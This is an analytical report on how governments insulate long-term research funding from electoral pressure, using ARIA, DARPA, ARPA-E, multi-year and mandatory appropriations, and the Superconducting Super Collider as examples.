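# Insulating long-horizon public research funding from electoral pressure

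## Why elections shorten a government's view of research

Governments pay for research in their own laboratories, through grants to universities and through contracts with firms. Much of that work needs ten years or more of steady funding before it yields anything, while most elected governments face an election every four or five years. Electoral pressure is the influence of the next election on what a government funds, speeds up, cuts or stops. Insulation means any rule that makes changing a decision slower, harder or more visible for elected politicians, while still allowing them to change it.

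In the United States, calls to protect research funding are as old as large-scale public science. Vannevar Bush, who ran the American research office during the Second World War, proposed in a 1945 report that Washington set up an agency to fund science and give it "stability of funds" so that researchers could take on long programmes. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), a study of delayed grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), takes up his point and argues that the grant system that followed has been unstable enough to harm both scientists and science. One concern is that a lapse in funding can drive researchers out of the field after they have acquired scarce skills at high cost to themselves and the public.

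Governments have tried four main ways to protect programmes that politicians might abandon too early. A minister can leave the choice of projects to an arm's-length agency, a publicly funded body that makes its own operating decisions, such as the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) or Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A legislature can commit money for several years at once, or under a standing law that needs no annual vote. It can give a decision to an independent board, as many countries do with interest rates. Or it can write a review gate into law, so that a programme may not continue past a certain point until a named person or body has made a specified finding. It is much less clear that these methods suit a programme that politicians might refuse to stop, such as a state project building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day).

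### How the election date enters the reckoning

Filippetti and Vezzani (2020), in *The political economy of public research*, give several reasons why research is a poor way to win votes. Voters prefer near-term results because distant ones are less certain and harder to calculate. Politicians prefer projects they can claim credit for, such as a local road, to general advances in knowledge, which nobody can trace to a particular politician. Interest groups with short horizons add to the pressure for near-term results. Filippetti and Vezzani give the example of President George W. Bush's 2006 plan to double basic research spending over a decade. Congress, divided by party and busy with other budget priorities, did not appropriate the money.

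In an invented example, a ministry runs a research project that could reach a public demonstration before the next election if it skipped a year of safety tests. The demonstration would bring the country jobs and prestige worth 10 before the vote. Skipping the tests would also create a 30% chance of an accident after the vote that would do 50 in harm, so the expected harm is 15. The government thinks it has an even chance of being out of office by then, so it gives that harm half weight, or 7.5. It therefore expects to gain 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and skips the tests, even though the country's expected loss is 15 − 10 = 5.

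The incumbent knows the true odds but expects someone else to answer for half of the damage. If it gives the later harm a weight of *w*, it proceeds whenever 10 is greater than 15*w*, or when *w* is below two thirds. Ministers have a higher *w* if they care about the country for its own sake or about their party's reputation in ten years' time, or if their voters can see the harm coming. If the accident were due before the vote, *w* would be 1 and the same people would run the tests.

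The same half weight also produces the opposite mistake. A slow research programme might cost 10 now and return 15 after the election.

| Decision | Before the vote | After the vote | Total for the country | Total as the incumbent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on with the hazardous project | +10 | −15 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Pay for the slow programme | −10 | +15 | +5 | −2.5 |

The incumbent government continues a project it should stop and declines to fund a programme it should keep. Most writing on research funding is about the second mistake.

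Insulation changes this calculation by adding a penalty for skipping the tests. Suppose a law requires the minister to publish reasons and win a vote in parliament before skipping them, and suppose the incumbent counts that trouble as a loss of 3. This exceeds the gain of 2.5, so the tests go ahead. A lawful way for elected politicians to set aside an insulated body's decision, like this one, is called an override. One reason to allow overrides is that the safety testers may be wrong. If the expected harm were really 5, the country would gain 5 by skipping the tests, and the incumbent, who would count a gain of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, would skip them despite the penalty of 3. But a government that is nearly sure of defeat might give the original harm only a tenth of its weight. It would then count a gain of 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which easily outweighs the penalty. A fixed penalty therefore restrains moderately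 short-sighted governments but fails to restrain the most short-sighted ones.

### Does research money follow the electoral calendar?

There is decent evidence that elections affect public spending in general. In *Electoral effects on the composition of public spending and revenue*, Morozumi, Veiga and Veiga (2014) used budget data for up to 107 countries from 1975 to 2010 and found that, in some political settings, incumbents create a budget cycle around elections, mostly by raising current rather than capital spending and by cutting taxes. Research is more like capital spending because its benefits come years after the money is spent, so one would expect it to lose ground to current spending when an election is near.

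In the most direct test, *Politically driven cycles in fiscal policy*, Castro and Martins examined whether 18 European countries spent more per head in national election years between 1990 and 2012, after allowing for the previous year's spending, income per head, population, relative prices and fixed differences between countries and years. Total spending was about 1.2% higher in election years, with increases in areas that voters can see: general public services rose by 3.6%, social protection by 1.6% and education by 1.2%, with the education increase coming from pre-primary and primary schools.

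They also broke the budget into finer categories, ten of them for research, using data from up to 17 countries from 1995 to 2012. Spending in nine of the ten shows no detectable change with elections. Spending on the tenth, health research, rises by 6.1% in election years, with a standard error of 2.5 points. This may be a false positive, since ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. But hospital spending also rose in election years, and ministers plausibly like to announce money for cures.

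For basic research, where the theory applies most strongly, the estimate is a fall of 1.6%, with a standard error of 13.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether elections affect basic research.

A change of government may matter more than an approaching vote. In *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States*, Furnas, Fishman and colleagues (2025) tracked 171 federal accounts for science and research from 1980 to 2020 and compared years of Republican and Democratic control, holding the size of the federal budget constant. The average account received about $150 million more when Republicans controlled the House of Representatives and about $100 million more under a Republican president. With a fuller set of control variables, the differences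 had the same direction and roughly the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Party control changed only a few times in those forty years, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of accounts suggests, and Furnas and colleagues warn against interpreting the pattern as causal. The data also end in 2020, before the White House proposed large cuts to science agencies.

The stability of research funding may matter as much as its level. Baccini and Urpelainen (2012), in *Legislative fractionalization and partisan shifts to the left increase the volatility*, studied public spending on energy research in the member states of the International Energy Agency from 1981 to 2007. They found larger unpredictable swings in spending where many parties divided the legislature and after governments shifted to the left, but not after shifts to the right. Spending in the United States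 was unusually stable even though Congress votes on most research money every year, which is hard to reconcile with the view that annual budget votes cause instability.

The evidence on whether politics affects the choice of projects is mixed. Furnas and colleagues examined $1.3 trillion of US grants made between 1952 and 2019 and found that the shares going to broad fields such as engineering or economics hardly differed with party control of Congress, which they suggest may be due to peer review. They also describe three attempts by prominent House Republicans between 2009 and 2012 to cut or abolish National Science Foundation funding for political science, and decades of budget riders that limited federal money for research on embryonic stem cells and gun violence. Broad fields are a coarse measure of political influence, since a restriction on gun research would barely change the share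 going to the medical sciences.

A government can also put pressure on research without a rider. Early in 2025 the US administration began to screen federally funded research for a list of words to avoid. *Science under Threat?* (2026) finds that economists at universities that depended more on federal money then cut their use of these words in work on gender, race and the environment. The decline extended to papers that acknowledged no federal funding. Part of it came from papers whose central question concerned those topics, so at least some economists seem to have changed their subject, not only their wording. The study covers one discipline in one country, and it shows the effect of a new government rather than an upcoming election. Still, it is the clearest sign among these studies that political pressure can affect the content of research without any change in the law.

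The literature is thin. Filippetti and Vezzani remark that economists have long studied the politics of welfare, inflation and deficits but have almost ignored the politics of public research. In their own comparison of 41 countries, public research spending was higher under parliamentary government, proportional voting and two-chamber legislatures. Even that finding is unsettled, since governments elected under majoritarian rules budgeted more for research in 25 OECD countries between 1981 and 2014. The claim that elections systematically lead governments to underfund research therefore rests mainly on theory, with some support from the studies of volatility and content and very little from the studies of election years. Spending totals can hardly capture what happened to the hazardous project in the example, because a ministry that skips a year of tests may spend the same amount, and none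 of these studies measured decisions to halt work.

### A budget, a choice of projects and a decision to stop

People who call for insulation rarely say what they want to protect. Furnas and colleagues, for instance, suggest that multi-year appropriations (laws that permit a public body to commit money) or independent advisory boards could help insulate research funding from short-term political shifts. These remedies protect different things. A multi-year appropriation protects a budget, so that a laboratory can hire for five years without fearing next year's vote. An advisory board can help protect the choice of projects by making it harder for a minister to move money towards a marginal district or away from an unwelcome subject. Neither necessarily protects a decision to stop a project when politicians want the work to continue.

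Protecting a research budget can make the research harder to stop. A legislature might guarantee a laboratory 100 million a year for ten years, only for the laboratory's safety staff to conclude in the fourth year that the next experiment could release something they cannot contain. If the money depended on an annual vote, the legislature could stop the work by declining to pay for year five, and a deadlock between two chambers would have the same effect. The guarantee is meant to prevent both, so a halt requires either a new law or an order from the laboratory's director, whose staff, contracts and reputation depend on continuing the work.

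The guarantee changed what happens if nobody acts at a decision point. The work now continues unless someone intervenes, whereas under annual votes it stopped unless someone renewed it. This solves the problem for the slow programme in the table, but it makes matters worse for the hazardous project, because an incumbent who wants its demonstration before the election no longer has to do anything to get it.

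A legislature might try to fix this by creating a safety board with the power to halt experiments. But if the board's funding still needs a vote each year, politicians who want the experiment can leave the laboratory's funding guarantee untouched and refuse to pay for the board's inspectors. The programme would then be better protected than the power to stop it, even though an official description could truthfully call both bodies independent.

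### Four questions to ask of any device

Calling a research agency "independent" in a statute does little by itself to stop politicians from steering it. According to Furnas and colleagues, American politicians ordinarily steer research agencies by setting their budgets, attaching conditions to the money, appointing their leaders and overseeing those leaders' work. A safeguard that blocks one of these routes may leave the others open. Asking four questions exposes most of the gaps.

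1. Who appoints and dismisses the people who decide? A minister who can replace the head of an agency at will has no need to overrule the agency. The law stays as it was, and the next head takes a different view.

2. Who controls the money? The question covers two budgets, that of the programme and that of whoever may stop it. It also covers timing, because a legislature that has promised ten years of funds may still be able to release them one year at a time.

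3. What is the default? Deadlock is common in politics, so the outcome that needs no action starts with a large advantage. A rule under which a programme lapses without a fresh approval favours stopping, and a rule under which it runs until someone objects favours continuing. Neither is right for every case.

4. How quickly and how visibly can politicians override the decision? An override that demands a public vote gives opponents time to organise and gives voters someone to blame. One that a minister can sign in private costs almost nothing at the ballot box. Speed matters in relation to the calendar: if the vote is five months away, a six-month procedure removes the chance of a demonstration before polling day, while at the start of a four-year term the same procedure is only a nuisance.

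## Research agencies kept at arm's length from ministers

When a department runs its own research programme, the minister can redirect the work by instructing civil servants. At an arm's-length agency, the board and staff choose the projects, hire the people and sign the grants without asking the minister about each case. Such an agency has less power than a regulator. A medicines regulator can forbid a company to sell a drug, but a research agency that considers an experiment dangerous can only stop funding it, and the scientists may continue with other funding.

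Britain's ARIA and America's DARPA do similar work. Parliament wrote ARIA's independence into a statute in 2022, whereas DARPA has lasted since 1958 with almost no legal independence from the Defense Department.

### What the ARIA Act protects

Boris Johnson's government created ARIA, modelled on DARPA, to fund research with a high chance of failure and a large possible payoff. The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* makes ARIA a separate legal body rather than a servant of the Crown. Section 3 lets it give particular weight to the possible benefits of research with a high risk of failure, which helps it defend failed projects to auditors.

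Under section 8, ministers may not dissolve ARIA until ten years after the Act passed in February 2022. After that, they may do so by regulations, which they draft themselves, but both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft under section 10. Ministers must also consult ARIA and anyone else they think appropriate.

The ten-year bar covers only regulations. Parliament can repeal the Act whenever a majority wants to, because no British parliament can bind its successors. In the long run, section 8 makes ARIA easier to close. Without it, abolition would normally take a new Act, but from February 2032 regulations approved by one vote in each House will be enough, and they may also repeal the Act that created the agency. The House of Lords could still block the regulations, whereas it can only delay most bills, by about a year, but it very rarely rejects regulations.

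Ministers have little direct say over who runs ARIA. The Secretary of State (the minister responsible for ARIA) appointed the first chief executive, but the chair of ARIA's board appoints the rest after consulting the other non-executive members. A minister can veto the chair's choice, or remove a serving chief executive, only on grounds of national security. A chief executive may serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

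ARIA's board is much more exposed to ministers than its chief executive is. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the other non-executive members, except the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who has a seat by right. Non-executives must form a majority. Under paragraph 6 of Schedule 1, the minister may remove these appointees for long absence, for unfitness, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate", which is broad enough to make the first two grounds almost redundant. A court could quash an irrational dismissal, but a minister who wants a different chief executive can replace the chair and wait for the chief executive's term to end. A new board might remove the chief executive sooner, because the chief executive is an ARIA employee and loses the post on leaving its staff.

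Section 5 gives ministers their greatest power over ARIA's work. A minister who considers it "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security" may direct how ARIA carries out its functions, and ARIA must comply. The section does not require the minister to consult ARIA, inform Parliament or publish the direction. A minister could use it to stop a project, or to make ARIA continue one that its own staff wanted to stop. It would easily cover an AI project with military uses.

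Under section 4 of the Act, the Secretary of State "may" make grants to ARIA and attach conditions to them. The Act sets no minimum, so a minister could stop funding ARIA without abolishing it. ARIA also needs the minister's consent for staff pay, which matters because it competes with technology firms for scientists.

Much of ARIA's day-to-day freedom comes from the *ARIA Framework Agreement*, a less binding document that it negotiated with its then sponsor, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In it, DSIT accepts that ARIA, not ministers, will choose the programmes. DSIT also needs ARIA's consent to review the agency's performance before a formal review in 2032. The Treasury asked for one business case for ARIA's whole first settlement rather than one for each programme. In 2022 the Chancellor allowed 24 senior posts to exceed the usual pay thresholds for ten years.

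None of this binds a later government, because the agreement conveys no legal powers or responsibilities. The two parties had until January 2026 to update it, but in June 2026 the web page for DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) still listed April 2023 as the date of the last revision. A month later, Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded DSIT, one of the parties. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that the decision prompted an urgent question in the Lords. The reorganisation did not affect the Act, because its powers belong to "the Secretary of State" and not to a named department.

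### ARIA's budget and its first political strains

ARIA was initially promised £800 million, according to techUK's *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA*. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, kept the agency its predecessor had created and increased its funding. In the June 2025 spending review, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, as Times Higher Education reported in *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). That October, DSIT (2025) published yearly figures: £184 million in 2025/26, £220 million in 2026/27, £300 million in each of the next two years and £400 million in 2029/30. The last four total £1.22 billion.

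This record is weak evidence of how well the Act works, because the new government liked ARIA. The yearly figures are not guaranteed either, since DSIT called them a guide and kept the freedom to move money away from work that disappointed it. Parliament votes ARIA's grant each year as part of the sponsor department's budget. ARIA draws the grant in instalments, and any money it has not drawn by the end of the year lapses.

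Signed contracts may protect ARIA better than the plan does. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), by July 2026 the agency had 86 staff, had committed over £500 million and was supporting more than 200 research teams. A minister who suddenly cut off the grant would have to explain what would happen to those teams.

The first serious strain came over the agency's leadership. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had been reappointed from September 2025. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was taking a senior role at the US AI company Anthropic. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government how it had safeguarded confidence in ARIA's independence, in a letter headed *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Clifford resigned on 6 September, with a transition period until 6 November.

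The science minister, McDonald (2026), then told the committee that three conditions applied during the transition. Clifford must stay out of decisions that could favour Anthropic, ARIA must report to the department every fortnight on how it is applying the safeguards, and ARIA should not agree any partnerships with Anthropic. The last condition had an obvious justification, but it also let the department limit whom ARIA could work with without a national security direction. The department will now choose the next chair.

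Parliament has also put pressure on ARIA. At a Lords hearing on 8 September, former science minister Paul Drayson pressed its new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, on why most of the partners that help turn its research into companies came from the United States. Fisher said the partners had to set up British operations and invest all the money in Britain, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). Drayson had no power to change ARIA's choices, but ARIA has reason to take such questions seriously because it depends on an annual grant.

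### DARPA's freedom rests on custom

The US Defense Department set up DARPA, originally called ARPA, by internal directive in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency is still part of the department. Its director reports to an under secretary, has no fixed term and needs no Senate confirmation, so a defence secretary can replace the director at will. New administrations usually appoint their own. Victoria Coleman became director in September 2020 and left when the presidency changed hands four months later.

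DARPA's freedom lies with its programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years. They design a programme, pick the teams and drop the ones that disappoint, without putting each choice to a panel of outside reviewers. Because they expect to leave soon, they have less reason to please superiors for the sake of a promotion. But rapid turnover also means that a hostile director could replace most of them within one presidential term by choosing the new recruits. ARIA copied DARPA's short terms.

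DARPA's funding goes through the ordinary budget process. The Pentagon submits the agency's request as part of the president's budget, and Congress votes the money by research area in the annual defence bill. At a September 2025 hearing, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), Onwurah put DARPA's budget at $4 billion a year, compared with £1 billion over five years for ARIA.

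Politicians have overridden the custom several times. DARPA lost its space programmes to NASA and the armed services within about two years of its founding. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose, and the agency moved away from basic science. In 2003, after a public outcry over privacy, Congress cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA programme to search personal records for signs of terrorism. Journalists later found that parts of the work continued under the intelligence agencies.

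The custom has otherwise held, probably more because of DARPA's reputation and its military customers than because of its place on an organisation chart. DARPA can point to the origins of the internet, so it does not need a ten-year clause. Fisher, who worked at DARPA for seven years, told the Lords that the main difference between the agencies was that "Aria still has to prove its existence".

### How Congress kept ARPA-E alive

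ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, had no such reputation when Donald Trump's first administration tried to abolish it. Congress had created the agency by law in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. Trump's budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2021 all proposed eliminating it, but Congress funded it every time and raised its annual appropriation from $306 million in 2017 to $427 million in 2021. Republicans controlled both chambers when Congress passed the first two of those budgets, so the president's own party also chose to keep the agency.

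The administration also tried to hold back money Congress had already approved. In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Energy Department had unlawfully withheld $91 million from ARPA-E, and the department released the money.

ARPA-E survived because Congress controls spending and was willing to defy the executive. Parliament could not protect ARIA in the same way, because only ministers may propose public spending in Britain. MPs may vote to reduce a department's budget but not to increase it, and most MPs normally belong to the governing party. If a British government stopped funding ARIA, MPs who supported the agency could not vote to restore the money.

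Officials could still have ended a single hazardous project. But a president who wanted to pause all of ARPA-E's work for two years on safety grounds would have faced the same votes in Congress and the same ban on withholding money.

### A hostile government in 2029

Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. Suppose a party that regards ARIA as a waste of money wins it.

| What the new government wants to do | What it needs |
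|---|---|
| Replace the chair and most other non-executive members | A minister's decision |
| Shrink the grant or attach new conditions | A minister's decision, within a departmental total that Parliament votes each year |
| Tear up the framework agreement or refuse consent to new pay deals | A minister's decision |
| Order ARIA to stop or start particular work | A minister's decision, if the minister considers it necessary or expedient for national security |
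| Dissolve ARIA by regulations | A vote in both Houses, and only from February 2032 |
| Abolish ARIA before February 2032 | A new Act |
| Take a general power to choose projects or dismiss the chief executive | A new Act |

Passing a new Act takes time and attracts attention. The coalition government that took office in 2010 wanted to close or merge many public bodies, and its Public Bodies Act took from October 2010 to December 2011 to pass. The government of 2029 would have little reason to go through that process for ARIA, because the published budget plan stops in March 2030, almost two years before the bar on dissolution expires, and the new ministers would write the next plan. They could fund existing contracts but no new programmes. Fisher's first term must end by February 2031, and a chair chosen by those ministers would pick her successor.

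By February 2032 the agency might be a small staff winding down old grants, and the vote to dissolve it would be a formality. Ministers would not have needed a vote specifically on ARIA before then. The Act forces a government that wants to abolish the agency quickly and completely to say so in Parliament, but it does little to stop one that is content to underfund it severely.

Grant conditions are harder to judge. The Act puts no limit on them, and a minister might try to use them to steer ARIA towards favoured industries or away from an embarrassing subject. A court could decide that conditions amounting to running the agency defeat the Act's purpose, but ARIA would have to sue the department that funds it to get that ruling.

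### Do insulated agencies last longer?

The political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated. His article, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), undercuts the old belief that government agencies are permanent. Changes in political control were one of the main causes of termination. In later work, published in 2004, Lewis found that agencies lasted longer where their designers had limited the president's control over them.

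Britain is a harder test, since a government with a majority can usually change the law. Stephen Greasley and Chris Hanretty studied the survival of UK public bodies between 1985 and 2008 in *Credibility and Agency Termination under Parliamentarism* (2016). They found that bodies were less likely to be closed if their structure kept decisions at some distance from ministers to make the government's promises believable. So insulation seems to go with survival even where no separate legislature can block the executive.

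It is less clear that insulation is why these bodies survive. Politicians are more likely to protect an agency that already has powerful supporters, and that support may be the main reason it survives. Survival is also a weak measure of success. In such a study, ARIA would count as surviving even if a hostile government replaced its board and left it a tenth of its budget, which would give that government nearly everything it wanted. Research funders are also a small minority of public bodies, so an average across all public bodies may not describe ARIA well.

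### Secrecy, accountability and the power to stop

The usual objection to arm's-length agencies is that nobody voted for them. In ARIA's case, the complaint centres on its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request records from most British public bodies. ARIA's founders presented the exemption as a way to spare a small agency from bureaucracy.

Amin and Wichers show why critics want the exemption removed in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*. ARIA had allocated some £400 million in two years, of which £52 million went to nine firms based in the United States and three more with American headquarters that had set up British subsidiaries shortly before winning their awards. One venture capital firm received £10.9 million the day after it incorporated its British subsidiary. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to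 teams based in the UK, and that its contracts with foreign organisations ensure that the benefits return to Britain.

The two reporters found the payments in records that ARIA itself publishes, so the exemption had not hidden who got the money, but it makes it much harder to learn why ARIA chose these firms over others. Their outlet, Democracy for Sale, also won a legal challenge establishing that ARIA must answer requests for environmental information, which fall under separate rules. When peers raised the matter in July 2025, the minister said that ARIA complied fully with those rules and was committed to transparency. A Labour peer reminded her party that its front bench had sided with the critics on the issue when in opposition, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025).

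Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, told the Commons committee that the agency's exemption from freedom of information law was "not a mandate to operate in secret". ARIA publishes the thesis behind each programme early and invites comments, and the national auditor examines its accounts. These are real forms of openness, but ARIA chooses what to publish about its reasoning, a choice that the law takes away from other public bodies.

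The exemption also does almost nothing to protect ARIA from ministers. Section 6 of the Act obliges ARIA to give the Secretary of State any information they request in connection with their functions, with narrow exceptions for personal data and legal privilege. Outsiders can ask the department for information it holds, but ARIA has no duty to supply the department with material for its answer. If a minister informally pressured ARIA, journalists would therefore have one fewer place to look for evidence. Insulation works partly by making interference visible, so ARIA would probably be better protected without the exemption, though it would have some extra paperwork.

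At the same hearing, Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether the outside experts who oversee ARIA's programme on cooling the climate could order a project to stop. Gur said they could not. They can see all the project information, they reviewed the proposals ARIA intended to fund, and they may publish their concerns at any time without permission. He did not want to give them a veto because he thought a committee making the decisions would become conservative and settle for whatever all its members could accept.

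ARIA exists to back ideas that most experts would reject, which is a good reason to keep committees away from the choice of projects. But it is a poor reason to deny them the power to halt a dangerous project, since that power is meant to be used cautiously. ARIA's programme directors review every project each quarter. Within six months, the first director to launch a programme had decided to close two projects in it, both of which he had selected, because they were not what he had expected. Under the arrangements Gur described, an outside expert who thought a project had become dangerous could warn the public, but only ARIA's own managers, or a minister with grounds for a security direction, could order ARIA to stop it.

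## Multi-year and mandatory funding

ARIA's budget to 2030 is a plan that ministers can revise, because Parliament votes the agency's money one year at a time. A legislature can make research funding more secure by letting an agency keep funds for longer than a year, voting next year's funds early, or passing a standing law that provides money until it is repealed. Each method protects the money at a different stage between the law and the researcher's bank account, so a government that wants to stop the money can look for a stage that is still unprotected.

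### From a law to a payment

In the United States, the funding process usually starts with an authorisation, a law that sets up a programme and often specifies how much it may receive. Congress provides the money in a later vote, and the amount can be far less than it authorised. In 2022 it authorised $15.65 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) for 2024, but later provided about $9.1 billion.

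The appropriation comes next and sets how much the agency may commit, for what purpose and over what period. Congress provides most research money through annual bills, which normally need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Legislators can cut the sum or attach conditions. If a bill is not enacted by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, Congress must agree on a stopgap, usually at the previous year's level, or the agency shuts down.

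In the third step, apportionment, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides how much of its appropriation each agency may use and when. The agency can then make an obligation, a binding commitment such as a signed grant. Political appointees can delay obligations by holding up calls for applications or meetings of reviewers. If the appropriation expires during the delay, the agency can no longer use the money for new grants.

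Payment is the last step and often comes years after the agency signs the grant. Even after signing, the agency can suspend or terminate the grant and leave the university to sue.

| Type of money | How it works | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The agency must commit it within one fiscal year | That year's budget | Next year's vote, and any delay that lasts until 30 September |
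| Multi-year appropriation | The agency has two or more years to commit it | The obligation step, by allowing more time | Release by OMB, and cancellation of uncommitted money |
| No-year appropriation | The agency may commit it at any time | The obligation step, with no deadline | The same, with larger balances to attract raids |
| Advance appropriation | Congress votes now for a later fiscal year | The next appropriation vote | Cancellation before the year begins |
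| Mandatory funding | A standing law supplies the money | Every annual vote until the law expires | Repeal, expiry and interference with grants |
| Endowment | A fund invests capital and pays for research from the returns | The annual search for revenue | Rules on how much to pay out and to whom |

A multi-year grant is different from a multi-year appropriation. NIH gets most of its money in annual appropriations, yet it supports many projects for four or five years. It has normally committed money only for the first year and paid for each later year from that year's appropriation, if Congress supplied one. A researcher with a five-year award may therefore have only one year of secure funding. Conversely, an agency with a five-year appropriation could choose to give only one-year grants.

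Uncommitted balances are easy to divert to other purposes. The Defense Department has two years to commit its research money. When appropriations lapsed in October 2025, the administration reportedly used $8.0 billion of uncommitted 2025 research funds to pay troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The money was still available because of the second year, which was intended to help programme managers.

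Advance appropriations have a similar weakness, because Congress can cancel them before the money is spent. Congress began funding American public broadcasting two years ahead in the 1970s, partly to keep politicians from punishing stations for their coverage. In July 2025 it cancelled the $1.1 billion it had already approved for the following two years, and the corporation that distributed the money closed. The president had requested the cancellation under a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

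Mandatory funding can also be easier to repeal than it looks. The Senate can change it by simple majority through a budget procedure called reconciliation, so a party with 51 senators may find it easier to end a standing fund than to pass a cut in an ordinary appropriations bill. Ending the fund still requires the majority to pass legislation, whereas a hostile minority can deprive an annually funded programme of money by blocking a bill.

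### The Super Collider under annual votes

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that the Energy Department began to build in an 87-kilometre ring under Texas. President Reagan endorsed it in 1987, when its estimated cost was $4.4 billion. By 1991 the department's estimate had reached $8.25 billion, and in 1993 estimates passed $11 billion. Inflation caused some of the increase, but so did design changes and poor cost control. The foreign partners who were supposed to pay a share mostly did not.

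In 1992 the House voted to end the project, but the Senate rescued it. That November's election brought more than 100 new members into the House, many of whom had promised to reduce the deficit. In June 1993 the House voted 280 to 150 against the collider. The Senate again voted to keep it, but in October the House voted almost two to one against a compromise that included the money. Congress then approved $640 million to close the site. The government had spent about $2 billion and dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel.

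The Superconducting Super Collider is the standard example of what annual votes can do to long projects. It needed a majority in Congress every year for a decade, and lost it in the fourth year of serious construction spending. A multi-year appropriation probably would not have saved it. If Congress had appropriated the whole 1987 estimate at the start, the money would have run out with the collider less than half built, and the Department of Energy would have had to ask Congress for the rest. Guaranteed funding protects a project only up to the guaranteed amount, so a project whose costs double loses much of the protection.

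### Funds outside the ordinary budget

In 2015 the House passed a bill that would have given NIH $8.75 billion in mandatory funding over five years. Appropriators in both parties dislike such funds because they cannot control them. The version that became law in December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, authorised $4.8 billion for NIH over ten years but left Congress to appropriate it each year. To encourage appropriators to provide the money, the Act exempted it from the legal spending limits then in force. They could not use the exemption for anything else, so withholding the money would not free up room for other programmes.

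Congress appropriated the whole $4.8 billion on schedule, through three changes of president, but the schedule was uneven. The fund supplied $1.085 billion in 2023, $407 million in 2024 and, by the Congressional Research Service's figures, $127 million in 2025 and $226 million in 2026, its last year. The BRAIN Initiative, a programme it supported to map brain circuits, fell by about 40%, from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024, because the 2016 law had scheduled a decline in its money and Congress did not make up the difference.

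Congress has used mandatory funding for research that compares medical treatments. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up a trust fund for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a non-profit body, and financed it partly with a small yearly fee on health insurance for each person covered. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) appoints most of the institute's board. Republicans tried for years to repeal the Act, but they failed, so the fund kept paying. In December 2019, Congress renewed the fund for another ten years. Without the fee and trust fund, the institute would have needed to win a vote every year in a House that had repeatedly voted against the law that created it.

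Mandatory funding gives less security when it covers only a short period. NIH's research on type 1 diabetes has had a mandatory appropriation, separate from the annual appropriations bill, since the 1990s, but Congress has often extended it for only a year or two, and sometimes for a few months. The program received $159.2 million in 2025 and $200 million in 2026.

In 2004, after President George W. Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, California voters approved $3 billion in state bonds for a new stem cell institute, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. The legislature could amend the measure only after three years and with a 70% vote in both houses. Opponents' lawsuits delayed normal bond sales until 2007. The institute survived several state budget crises that forced deep cuts on universities. By 2019 it was running out of money for new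 grants, and in 2020 voters approved another $5.5 billion with 51% in favour.

That security had two drawbacks. Interest roughly doubled the cost of the first $3 billion, and outsiders were less able to correct problems. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, criticised the number of board members who came from institutions that could receive the grants, but the 70% rule that kept legislators away from the science also made it harder for them to reform the board.

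Australia's parliament created the Medical Research Future Fund as an endowment in 2015, and the government had built it up to A$20 billion by 2020. A separate board invests the capital, and the returns pay for research, up to a limit of A$650 million a year from 2022–23. The fund therefore does not depend on an annual appropriation that a health minister could cut. The choice of projects is less protected than the total funding, because the minister approves the spending after considering priorities set by an advisory board. Early awards drew criticism because some were made without open competition.

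President Obama's last budget, released in February 2016, requested $7.96 billion for the NSF, including $400 million in mandatory funding for a single year. The mandatory funding required a separate law, which the Republican Congress did not pass. The agency received $7.47 billion, almost exactly what it had received the year before. Even if Congress had passed the law, it would have done little to make the NSF's funding steadier, because the mandatory money would have lasted only one year, like an annual appropriation.

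By 2025 a different Congress was more willing to use mandatory funding, mainly for weapons. That July's reconciliation act gave the Defense Department $156.2 billion to spend by September 2029, including $250 million for "the advancement of the artificial intelligence ecosystem". A long period of availability lets officials spend the money slowly but does not require them to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department planned to use all of the $156.2 billion in 2026.

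### Congress votes the money and the White House holds it

The second Trump administration tested the American system at nearly every step. In May 2025 the president proposed cutting NIH's 2026 budget by about 40%. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that he also wanted to cut the NSF's budget by 57% and NASA's by 24%. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress but joined Democrats in rejecting almost all of the cuts.

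| Agency | 2025 budget | President's request for 2026 | What Congress enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | $47.0 billion | $27.9 billion | $47.5 billion |
| NSF | $9.1 billion | about $3.9 billion | $8.8 billion |
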